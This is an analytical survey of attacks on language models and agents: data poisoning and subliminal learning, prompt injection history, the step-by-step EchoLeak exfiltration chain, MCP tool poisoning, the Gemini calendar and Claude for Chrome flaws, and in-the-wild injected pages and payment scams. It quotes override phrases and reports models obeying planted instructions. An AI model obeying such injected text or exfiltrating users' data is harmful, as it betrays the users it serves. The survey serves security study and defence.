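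They tested a range of LoRA ranks on Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The preference also failed to transfer when they adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

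The student's system prompt mattered just as much. When the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT during both training and testing, up to 97.9% of answers mentioned wolves. When the same student was tested with Qwen's usual prompt, only 0.9% did. In students trained with the usual prompt, switching off the correction at the single word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

Calling the effect an "artifact" may still understate the problem, because LoRA is very widely used and a weakness that appears only with LoRA would affect many real systems. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues limited their analysis to open models.

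An attacker can also strengthen the effect deliberately. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that worked with every teacher and student model they tried. The attack survived eleven defences that inspect or change the data, including one that had another model rewrite every example. They could also make the planted behaviour depend on a password. This is compatible with the findings on LoRA, because an engineered version can be robust even if the accidental effect is fragile. *Beyond Owls* (2026) claims that subliminal learning can transfer capabilities and backdoors as well as preferences.

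There is no general fix. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares models trained on several datasets and keeps a hidden trait from showing in the output. It works if only a minority of the datasets carry the trait, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one of them. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

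This was probably the hardest of the six discoveries to predict. Side channels, data poisoning, weight theft and jailbreaks were all established ideas, whether or not the published catalogues listed them at the time, and a tester could have applied any of them to a new feature. It is much less obvious why anyone would have checked lists of random numbers for a preference for cats.

### Discovery lags

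The discovery lag is the time between a feature entering use and the first public demonstration of an attack through it. For these six, it ranges from a few months to about six years. These figures are rough because features usually spread gradually, which makes the starting dates approximate, and because the end date depends on how broadly one defines the attack. For example, Whisper Leak came about three years after ChatGPT made streaming familiar, if it counts as a new attack. The lag is closer to 16 months if Whisper Leak is grouped with other side channels based on message size, because Weiss and colleagues had demonstrated one earlier.

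Even with exact dates, the average discovery lag would be misleading, because a feature's lag can be measured only after somebody finds an attack through it. The average therefore leaves out features with undiscovered attacks, and recent features are especially likely to be among them. For a feature that entered use in October 2025, the longest lag that could be recorded by October 2026 is one year, and an attack that takes three years to find will not appear until 2028.

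The six attacks also don't show how likely a new feature is to have a weakness, because they are known only from experiments that worked. A team that examines a feature and finds nothing has little to publish, so nobody knows whether researchers examined ten features to find these six attacks or several hundred. Ten would suggest that most new features are dangerous, and several hundred that most are fairly safe.

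Laboratory experiments also can't show how often criminals or governments use these attacks, because the researchers chose their own targets, often had the provider's permission and did not need to make a profit. A lack of known victims would not be very reassuring, because someone can record encrypted traffic without leaving a trace, and a poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

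In the table, a question mark indicates an uncertain date or a lag that depends on one.

| Discovery | Feature in use since | First public demonstration | Discovery lag | Fix and present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | 2019, with GPT-2's vocabulary | 2 February 2023 or earlier (?) | About 4 years (?) | OpenAI apparently patched ChatGPT in February 2023; researchers were still proposing repairs for other models in 2026 |
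| Many-shot jailbreaking | During 2023, as long context windows spread (?) | 2 April 2024; shorter versions in 2023 | 3 to 15 months (?) | Changing prompts before they reach the model helped greatly in one test; long contexts were still a weak point in late 2025 |
| Recovery of the final layer | Between 2020 and 2023 (?) | March 2024, by two groups | 3 months to nearly 4 years (?) | OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in 2024; present status uncertain |
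| Whisper Leak | Late 2022 or earlier, with streaming chatbots (?) | November 2025 for topics; by March 2024 for token lengths | 3 years for topics, 16 months for token lengths (?) | Several providers added partial protection in 2025; others declined |
| Poisoning with 250 documents | About 2019, with large-scale training on web text (?) | October 2025 for a fixed number; 2024 for a 0.1% share | About 6 years for a fixed number, 5 for a share (?) | No complete fix; further clean training can weaken a backdoor but doesn't always remove it |
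| Subliminal learning | 2023 or earlier, with fine-tuning on other models' text (?) | 2025 | At least 2 years (?) | No general fix; researchers disagree about how robust the effect is |

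## Case reports from deployed products

The laboratory discoveries mostly concerned single features, such as a long context window or a streamed reply. A finished product combines many features, and an attacker has to find a complete path from something they can control to something they want. Case reports describe such paths in products already in use. The earliest reports record the discovery of prompt injection.

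### How prompt injection came to light

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions. Earlier models continued whatever text they received. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), a retrospective by the head of an AI security company, argues that this training made prompt injection possible, because an attacker can't exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions until it has one. OpenAI warned in its release notes that models trained to follow users' instructions might be easier to misuse if someone asked for unsafe output. This warning covered malicious users but not text that overrides another person's instructions.

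Preamble's staff found that second case in early May 2022. They gave GPT-3 a list of sentences to label true or false, and added a line telling it to ignore its instructions and label a sentence about a banana as false, which it did. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the company's first email to OpenAI to 3 May and says OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day, and on 19 May it suggested ways to reduce the risk. The company called the attack "command injection", told nobody else about it, and applied for patents on defences, one of which would mark tokens as trusted or untrusted.

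Within ten days, on 13 May, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva had the same idea and asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, using the words "prompt-injection attack". The programmer Simon Willison usually gets credit for the name, but he came up with it four months later and now credits the earlier tweet (Willison, 2025).

Riley Goodside, a data scientist, made prompt injection famous with a demonstration he posted on Twitter. The Decoder dates the tweet to 12 September 2022, but Willison (2022), posting that day, dates it to 11 September, perhaps because of time zones. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt instead, and the model printed the taunt. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison explained that this was a security problem because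 developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string, the same mistake that causes SQL injection.

Preamble published an academic paper on the problem at about the same time, so Goodside's may not have been the first public account. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the paper came out only days before the first widely shared attack on a live product. The target was a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. On 15 September, people found that they could make it reveal its instructions or threaten the president. Hundreds joined in, and the bot soon went offline.

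Preamble released its emails on 22 September. The next day its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment on a post by Schneier (2022), saying he was ending the secrecy because of the news coverage and live attacks. Selvi (2022), in the NCC Group article *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events, with Cefalu's private report in May preceding Goodside's public one in September. Preamble gains commercially from having been first, but its dated emails are fairly good evidence.

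OpenAI therefore knew about the attack for four months while other companies, with no public warning, built products on its models. At least two people had the idea independently within two weeks, which suggests it wasn't very hard to find once models followed instructions.

The first fixes failed quickly. Willison hoped for an interface with separate places for instructions and data, but a reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's editing models already had this and the attack still worked on it. Goodside proposed formatting the user's text as a quoted JSON string. Brian Mastenbrook bypassed this with text that imitated the end of one quotation and the start of a new request, a technique similar to the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues described in 2026. By April 2023, Willison thought that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current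 models.

### Instructions in what the model reads

In all these attacks, the attacker typed directly to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) describes attacks on a mock assistant built with OpenAI's models. The assistant could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes. The researchers report that they built it before the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and similar products. To choose their attacks, they took existing lists of threats to ordinary computers and worked out how an injected prompt could produce each one. In one test, an email made the assistant forward that same email to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm does. In another, the assistant saved part of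 the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it followed the attacker's instructions again.

The researchers then tested the real Bing Chat. Microsoft's browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read the page the user was viewing, and the researchers hid instructions in a part of the page that browsers don't display. One set of instructions told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In a test conversation that began with tomorrow's weather, Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and then about their job. When the tester claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Later it offered a link whose address contained a scrambled version of the name, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. The instructions hadn't suggested any of these tactics.

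Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when the user typed a jailbreak, but the same text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft had filtered user messages but not web page content.

The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. They weren't sure it counted as a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts steer models. Their evidence is informal. They measured no success rates, tested Bing Chat only with pages on their own computers, and couldn't get access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became much less effective inside larger programs.

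Even so, this is the best counterexample so far to the idea that people find new vulnerability classes only after years of use. The researchers found this one by building the kind of product that was coming next and attacking it. Their paper mentions assistants that read an email containing instructions, open private data and send it out. Microsoft had been told of the general problem about two years before somebody demonstrated almost the same attack in one of its products.

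### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from office workers. It searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, and copies relevant passages into the context window. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a stranger could steal from that context window with a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the path:

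1. The stranger sends an email whose instructions seem to address the human recipient. It never mentions AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The email is long and has many sections, each posing as a guide to a different subject, such as staff induction or leave. Every section repeats the instructions. Copilot's search retrieves passages that resemble the question, so many different questions will bring one of them up.
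3. The employee asks an ordinary question. Copilot copies a section of the email into the context window, next to confidential material.
4. The instructions tell the reader to pick out the most sensitive item available and add it to the end of a web address. The model does so.
5. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognises only the usual way of writing them. The formatting language also allows the address to stand on a separate line, and the filter misses that version.
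6. The answer gives the address as the location of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click.
7. The Copilot page accepts images only from approved sites, mostly Microsoft's own. One of these, part of the chat service Teams, will fetch any address on request. The browser asks Teams for the image, Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives as part of the address.

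The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

Several of these steps use ordinary software flaws. A filter that catches one way of writing a link but misses another has the same weakness as the 1998 Microsoft page format that doubled quotation marks but did not account for numbers. The Teams step is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to fetch something for them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches it to an entry in OWASP's 2021 list of web vulnerabilities. Aim's researchers found it by working through the approved sites. Their first version required the employee to click a link. Their second went through SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, and required the employee to accept an invitation, while the Teams version required neither action.

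The language model contributes in the fourth step by selecting a secret from the context window for the attacker, who doesn't know what secrets are there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data. He accepts that OWASP's prompt injection category already covers it, but he wants finer categories. He gives the example of the stack overflow, a kind of buffer overflow. Naming it separately helped engineers build a defence specifically against it. This is a fair argument about threat catalogues, though Aim also sells a product against scope violations.

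EchoLeak was much more dangerous than an earlier attack on the same product, Copilot, because it didn't need a click, but it was hardly a new class of attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that in July 2024. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral, however, write that people had largely thought of such attacks as theoretical.

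According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and completed a fix on its own servers in May. The public announcement followed on 11 June. They report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers didn't need to act.

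Microsoft's confirmation makes this the best supported of the four product cases, but some details are still disputed. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page for customers, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. The setting may have arrived with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral say the patches reportedly added options of this kind. Severity is also a matter of judgement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, although both describe an attack that needs no privileges or user action.

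The fix closed one route of attack, but in June 2026 Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let outsiders obtain information from Copilot, again under the old category of command injection.

### Tool poisoning

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools. The user works in a client, such as the code editor Cursor, and adds servers, which are usually small programs on the user's computer. Each server offers tools and describes in plain language what each one does. The client copies these descriptions into the context window so that the model can use them.

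Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) reports that an attacker can put instructions to the model in a tool's description. The researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers and had a third field for a note. In its description, they told the model to read a file of passwords for other services and the user's private login key, put both in the note, and chat about arithmetic in the meantime. When the user asked Cursor for a sum, the model read the files and sent their contents to the tool.

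Cursor asked for permission first, but its dialogue box showed a shortened request that left out the contents of the note. Anthropic's standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The person could refuse this one, but had no way of knowing why they should.

A second experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. According to the adding tool's description, all email now had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it sent the email to the attacker without ever using the adding tool. One of the researchers, writing as lbeurerkellner (2025), explains that most clients join all the tool descriptions into one prompt, so each description can affect how the model uses the other tools.

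A server can also appear harmless until the user approves it and then change its description. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes a later demonstration by Invariant Labs that used this method against WhatsApp. A tool that offered a fact of the day changed its description to redirect the user's messages and attach earlier ones. A long run of spaces before the stolen text pushed it off the edge of Cursor's approval window.

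The change after approval is an old problem from software package indexes, as Invariant Labs says. The hidden text in the approval window is an ordinary interface design mistake. The new element is that a tool's description works as an instruction. Programmers have treated descriptions as notes for other programmers for decades, and descriptions in MCP still look like such notes.

Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in MCP. Willison disagrees that the fault lies in MCP, since the same thing can happen whenever a model has tools and reads untrusted text. He points out that even without a malicious server, a stranger could send the instructions in a WhatsApp message.

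The first experiment is also less alarming than it looks, because a malicious server installed on the user's computer can often read the user's files without tricking the model. It matters more for servers that run elsewhere. The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because the malicious server had no access of its own to the user's email and obtained it through the model.

The notification reports no vendor reply or fix. It recommends that clients show users the full descriptions, refuse any description that has changed since approval, and control the flow of data between servers. The first two measures are simple and would stop a description from changing secretly, but they won't help much if the user approves a long description without reading it. Invariant Labs sells tools for controlling the data flow.

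### The Gemini calendar flaw

Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's calendar and add events to it. In January 2026 The Hacker News reported that researchers at Miggo Security had used this to obtain details of private meetings.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about their schedule, for example whether they have any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads the day's events, including the invitation. The instructions tell it to summarise the victim's meetings, put the summary in the description of a new event, and give the victim a harmless answer. With the calendar settings that many companies use, the attacker can read the summary in the new event.

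None of these steps requires a conventional coding error. Calendars accept invitations from outsiders, the assistant is meant to create events, and colleagues share calendars on purpose. The defences that EchoLeak bypassed wouldn't have helped, because this attack used no link, image or outside server. The same article quotes the security firm Praetorian as saying that data can leak through anything a model can write to, including a form field or a log.

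A designer could have found both ends of this path in advance. Anyone listing entry and exit points would include event descriptions, which outsiders can write and Gemini can read, and new events, which Gemini can write. Indirect prompt injection had been public knowledge for almost three years. But it was easy to overlook that a new event is an exit only if someone else can see it, which depends on the customer's settings and not on Google's software.

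Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, but it is unclear what Google changed. A filter for suspicious invitations could still miss a better-worded one. Asking the user to confirm before Gemini creates an event would offer more protection, provided the confirmation request showed the event's description. Miggo did not say how many companies had settings that exposed them.

### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

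Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude read and use web pages for the user. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security published in July 2026. The extension has nine built-in tasks and starts one when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could produce a fake click with six lines of code, and Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar.

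Only the click is fake in this attack, and the model correctly carries out a task that Anthropic wrote. It isn't prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't write any text for the model. It also differs from the attack by Choi and colleagues on the same product, in which a forged record misled the model about which button it was pressing. The product lacked an ordinary check, since browsers label each click to show whether a person or a program produced it.

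The flaw is serious because the fake click starts an agent that can open the user's mail, while a fake click on a normal button has a limited effect. A small extension without permission to read Gmail could use Claude's permission instead, which makes Claude a confused deputy. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical if the user has turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because Claude then reads the mail silently.

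The attacker must first persuade the user to install a malicious extension or take over one the user already has. Even after making Claude read an email, the attacker still needs a way to get the contents. The finder assigned the severity ratings, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw. This case is the weakest evidence of the four, though nothing about it is technically surprising.

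### Why checking each component is not enough

Most of the components in EchoLeak worked as intended. The Teams function fetched addresses, and the browser loaded an image from an approved site. The engineers who wrote the Teams function had no particular reason to think about Copilot, and the engineers who approved Microsoft's own sites for images may not have known that one of them would fetch other addresses. The link filter had a flaw, but a reviewer who found it might have rated it minor because a user would still have had to click the bad link.

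*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail. Invisible text in an email instructed the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not detect it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

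The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. A system with 10 connected components has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh component adds another 10 pairs and 45 groups of three, each of which could need a test. In MCP, the user chooses the components, so a client's developer can't list the combinations in advance.

Most combinations are harmless, though, and reviewers can find many of the dangerous ones with a simple rule. Willison warns about any system that combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Suppose 3 of the 10 components bring in untrusted text, 4 others hold private data, 2 can send data out and 1 does none of these. Then 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 of the 120 groups of three are dangerous, and a reviewer can find them by labelling the 10 components instead of testing all 120 groups.

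The rule would have flagged EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Gemini flaw without anyone foreseeing the details. It also shows why counting groups can understate the danger, since a single component with all three properties is dangerous as soon as a model can use it. A mailbox often has all three, because strangers write to it, it holds private messages and it can send new ones. The WhatsApp server in Willison's example has them too.

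But the rule would flag nearly every useful assistant, so a developer can't use it to decide which ones to release. It also covers only data theft, and an agent can do harm without leaking private data, for example by buying the wrong product or deleting a file. A reviewer who applied the rule to Claude for Chrome would probably treat web pages and emails as the sources of untrusted input and overlook clicks.

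### How far the reports can be trusted

A case report proves that an attack path existed in one version of a product. Case reports are little help in estimating how many products have such paths because, as with the laboratory discoveries, nobody counts the searches that found nothing. A product with several published flaws, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, may be unusually insecure or may have attracted more researchers.

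All four product cases also come from security companies, which benefit from being first and from a high severity score. Aim and Invariant Labs both recommend their own products in their reports. These incentives are a reason to doubt the companies' claims about being first and about severity, but little reason to doubt that the attacks work. Invariant Labs published its code, so anyone with the same version of Cursor could check the result.

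The reports give less information about how reliably an attack works. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. Invariant Labs shows screenshots of successful runs. A success rate would help a company estimate its risk.

The table gives publication dates, but the finders knew of the flaws earlier. OpenAI had Preamble's report four months before the public demonstrations, and Microsoft had Aim's for about five months before publication. The discovery lag therefore includes time when the finder and the vendor kept the flaw secret. For prompt injection, this was about half of the total lag. Question marks mean the same as in the table of laboratory discoveries.

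| Case | Feature in use since | First public demonstration | Discovery lag | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | January 2022, with InstructGPT; early 2023 for assistants that read web pages (?) | September 2022 (direct); February 2023 (indirect) | About 8 months (direct); a few weeks at most (indirect) (?) | No general fix |
| EchoLeak | November 2023, with the general release of Microsoft 365 Copilot (?) | June 2025; an earlier version that needed a click dates from 2024 | About 19 months (?) | Microsoft fixed this path in May 2025 |
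| Tool poisoning | November 2024, with MCP | April 2025 | Just over 4 months | No general fix; clients can show descriptions and block changes |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Uncertain | January 2026 for this path | Uncertain | Google fixed it after Miggo's report; details unclear |
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | August 2025, as a limited preview (?) | July 2026 | About 11 months (?) | Unclear |

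## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Researchers found EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw, and their reports show what a skilled attacker could do. In 2026 several security teams searched public web pages and criminal forums to learn what criminals actually do. An injected instruction causes harm only if someone publishes it, an agent reads it, the agent obeys, and somebody loses money, data or files as a result. Nearly all the public evidence is about the first step, publication.

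### Injected instructions on web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a large search of this kind. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. Software first picked out pages containing well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or variations on "ignore previous instructions". Google then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding text, and people checked the results.

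The second and third stages were necessary because most pages with these phrases were research papers, tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Even a harmless warning can look like an attack, because it can also be an instruction to any model that reads the page. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its article on injected web pages by asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

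Much of what remained was harmless or merely self-serving. Some site owners had hidden a line as a prank to make assistants change their tone. Others asked assistants to add context to their summaries or to recommend the owner's business over its rivals. Many asked AI programs to stay away, but one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google counted two categories as malicious, data theft and destruction. It found only a few attempts at data theft, and its published example came from a site owner who seemed to be experimenting. It found no significant use of the more advanced data theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Attempts at destruction included commands to delete every file on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

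The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number of malicious pages would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute figures, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for changes in the archive's size. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so a larger snapshot could explain the whole increase.

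The security company Forcepoint published the results of a smaller search in the same week. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites that the company found by searching for four phrases, two of which differ by one word. In the table, a comment is a note in a page's code that browsers don't display.

| What the text asked an AI reader to do | Where the text was |
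|---|---|
| Send a secret API key, and not reveal "the flag" | Comment |
| Refuse to discuss the page on copyright grounds, and write a poem about corn | Hidden text |
| Open the site's administration page | Comment |
| Send users to the site | Tiny, nearly transparent text |
| Credit the site's author, and keep mentioning cows | Hidden text in the footer |
| Delete what may be a folder of backups | Visible text |
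| Pay $5,000 through PayPal | Comment |
| Change its answer | Hidden text |
| Refuse to respond | Comment labelled "AI funnies" |
| Donate money through the payment company Stripe | Page metadata |

Sewani reads most of these as serious attacks, but several look more like jokes. In hacking competitions, "the flag" is the secret that players try to find, so the first page may well be part of a puzzle. He suggests that the label "AI funnies" was meant to mislead anyone who inspected the code, but a simpler explanation is that whoever wrote it found it funny.

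He also concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but the post documents no agent taking such an action and no victim. His evidence of organised attackers is that several sites share a template, but this would also happen if people copied the same example from a tutorial. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two searches and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

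### Attempts to take money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two attempts that are much harder to dismiss as jokes. The first used a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with an error might find it. They used off-screen text and search-engine metadata to tell the agent that buying a $3 licence would fix the error. The agent could pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and would get a worthless key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same account, each linked to a similar website.

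The second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Its hidden text contained instructions for models to rank the fake site first and treat it as the official one.

Zscaler built an agent and ran it on both sites with 26 different models. Four of them paid for the licence: two of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent had no spending limit and was allowed to choose which tools to use, so the test was close to the attacker's best case. But Zscaler does not say how many times it tried each model, and a model that resists the attack once may fail on a later attempt.

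In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when the genuine one was there for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. This finding is rather encouraging and easy for designers to act on, since they can often supply the address of the real site.

Zscaler says these results show "measurable real-world impact", but it ran the payment test in a sandbox with no real money. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but all were larger than the price on the website, so they probably came from something else. Card payments made by agents would not appear in the wallet, and nobody outside the payment company could easily check for them. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a few dollars is unlikely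 to set off a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. A low price would also make victims less likely to notice and complain.

These attempts can easily be misreported as having caused harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states in its AI-written summary that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's own report documents no loss by anyone using an agent.

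### Tools on sale to criminals

Criminal forums give some idea of what attackers may do next. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed forums were offering software to generate indirect prompt injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. The email generator writes instructions in white text on a white background, which a person won't see but an assistant may read. The calendar generator puts them in what looks like a meeting agenda. Some sellers also plan to hide instructions in online advertisements, so that the instructions would appear on websites the attacker doesn't control.

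The products still seem crude. One puts its instruction in a part of the PDF file that, according to Proofpoint, an agent might never process. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. An advertisement for a tool is weaker evidence than a customer's successful use of it.

The tools also resemble published research. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page in 2023, and Miggo Security reported the attack on Gemini through calendar invitations six months before Proofpoint found a generator for such invitations. The sellers may have copied the idea, although criminals already used calendar invitations to send people links to fake login pages.

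Criminal interest in these attacks is growing, if forum posts are a fair guide. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports on a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight, covering February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. Jailbreaking was still the most popular topic, and discussion of it rose by roughly three quarters.

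Forum posts are a poor measure of attacks, though. In the same study, mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, which Bitsight thinks is partly due to police action and moves to private channels. Counts of forum posts are not enough to show that ransomware attacks halved or that attacks on agents rose by two thirds.

One seller on these forums offers a hacking agent that runs on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a commercial model. The keys' owners therefore pay for attacks on other people. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight could not verify. Stealing keys is an old kind of crime and doesn't require prompt injection.

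### The case that missing classes matter little

These observations support a practical objection to worrying about undiscovered vulnerability classes. Attackers mostly seem to use a few simple techniques that researchers described years ago. Google found little sign of the advanced methods already published in security research, and criminals have even less need for unpublished ones. A company with a limited budget would then do better to fix the weaknesses it knows about, and an incomplete list of classes might do it very little harm.

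Proofpoint's experience strengthens this argument. The company filters its customers' email, so it sees messages that a search of public web pages would miss, but it had not seen attackers hide instructions for AI systems in this way regularly or on a large scale. It speculates that criminals have little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still works well.

The objection is hard to fault as advice on what to fix first, but the evidence for its broader conclusion, that the missing classes are unimportant, is much weaker.

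### What the searches could not find

Google's first stage searched for known phrases, so it could not find malicious pages that lacked them. If the archive held 1,000 malicious pages with a known phrase, the first stage could find at most those 1,000, whether the archive held no other malicious pages or 10,000 more. The later stages could only remove pages from that selection. Google acknowledges that it might miss uncommon wording.

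Many of the best attacks that researchers have demonstrated, including EchoLeak and agent data injection, don't need such a phrase, so they might not have passed Google's first stage even if they had been on a page in the archive.

The Common Crawl archive also leaves out websites that require a login, which excludes most social media as well as mailboxes, company documents and calendars. An attacker could have exploited EchoLeak or the Gemini calendar flaw without publishing a web page. Attackers have also put prompts inside malware to disrupt AI systems that analyse it (The Hacker News, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis*, 2026).

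Searches elsewhere have found more serious activity. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills, add-ons that give agents extra functions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*, the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. The higher figure is only about 0.3% of the skills examined, and part of the rise may reflect growth in the number of skills or better detection. Some of the blocked skills stole data or installed ordinary malware, while others overrode the user's instructions or subtly changed how the agent behaved.

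Bitsight's forum members were also discussing a campaign that used about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. The trick is familiar, but anyone who assessed the threat to agents by looking only at web pages would have missed it.

Successful attacks may also be harder to observe than failed ones. A failed injection can sit on a public page for months, where any researcher can find it. If an attack on a company's assistant works, the evidence is in the company's private logs, if it kept any, and the company may not know what to look for. An attacker with a valuable new method also has good reason to save it for a few chosen targets rather than put it on public websites. The absence of confirmed victims is therefore some evidence, but not very strong evidence, that successful attacks were rare in early 2026.

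If Proofpoint is right about incentives, the current low level of attacks depends on costs and returns that could change quickly. Suppose visiting agents used Zscaler's 26 models equally often, and each could pay $3 without asking its user. If 4 of the 26 models paid, the fake licence would earn an average of 46 cents per visit, and the attacker would need about 2,200 visits to make $1,000. Few agents could spend money without asking in 2026, so the scheme looks like a poor business. If more agents had access to money, the same web page would become more profitable without any new technique. Google expects attacks to increase for similar reasons, because agents can now do more for an attacker and automation has made attacks cheaper.

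Low early use of an attack can be a poor guide to its later importance. David C estimates that SQL injection attacks peaked more than a decade after the first public account of them, so a survey in 1999 would probably have made the whole class look unimportant.

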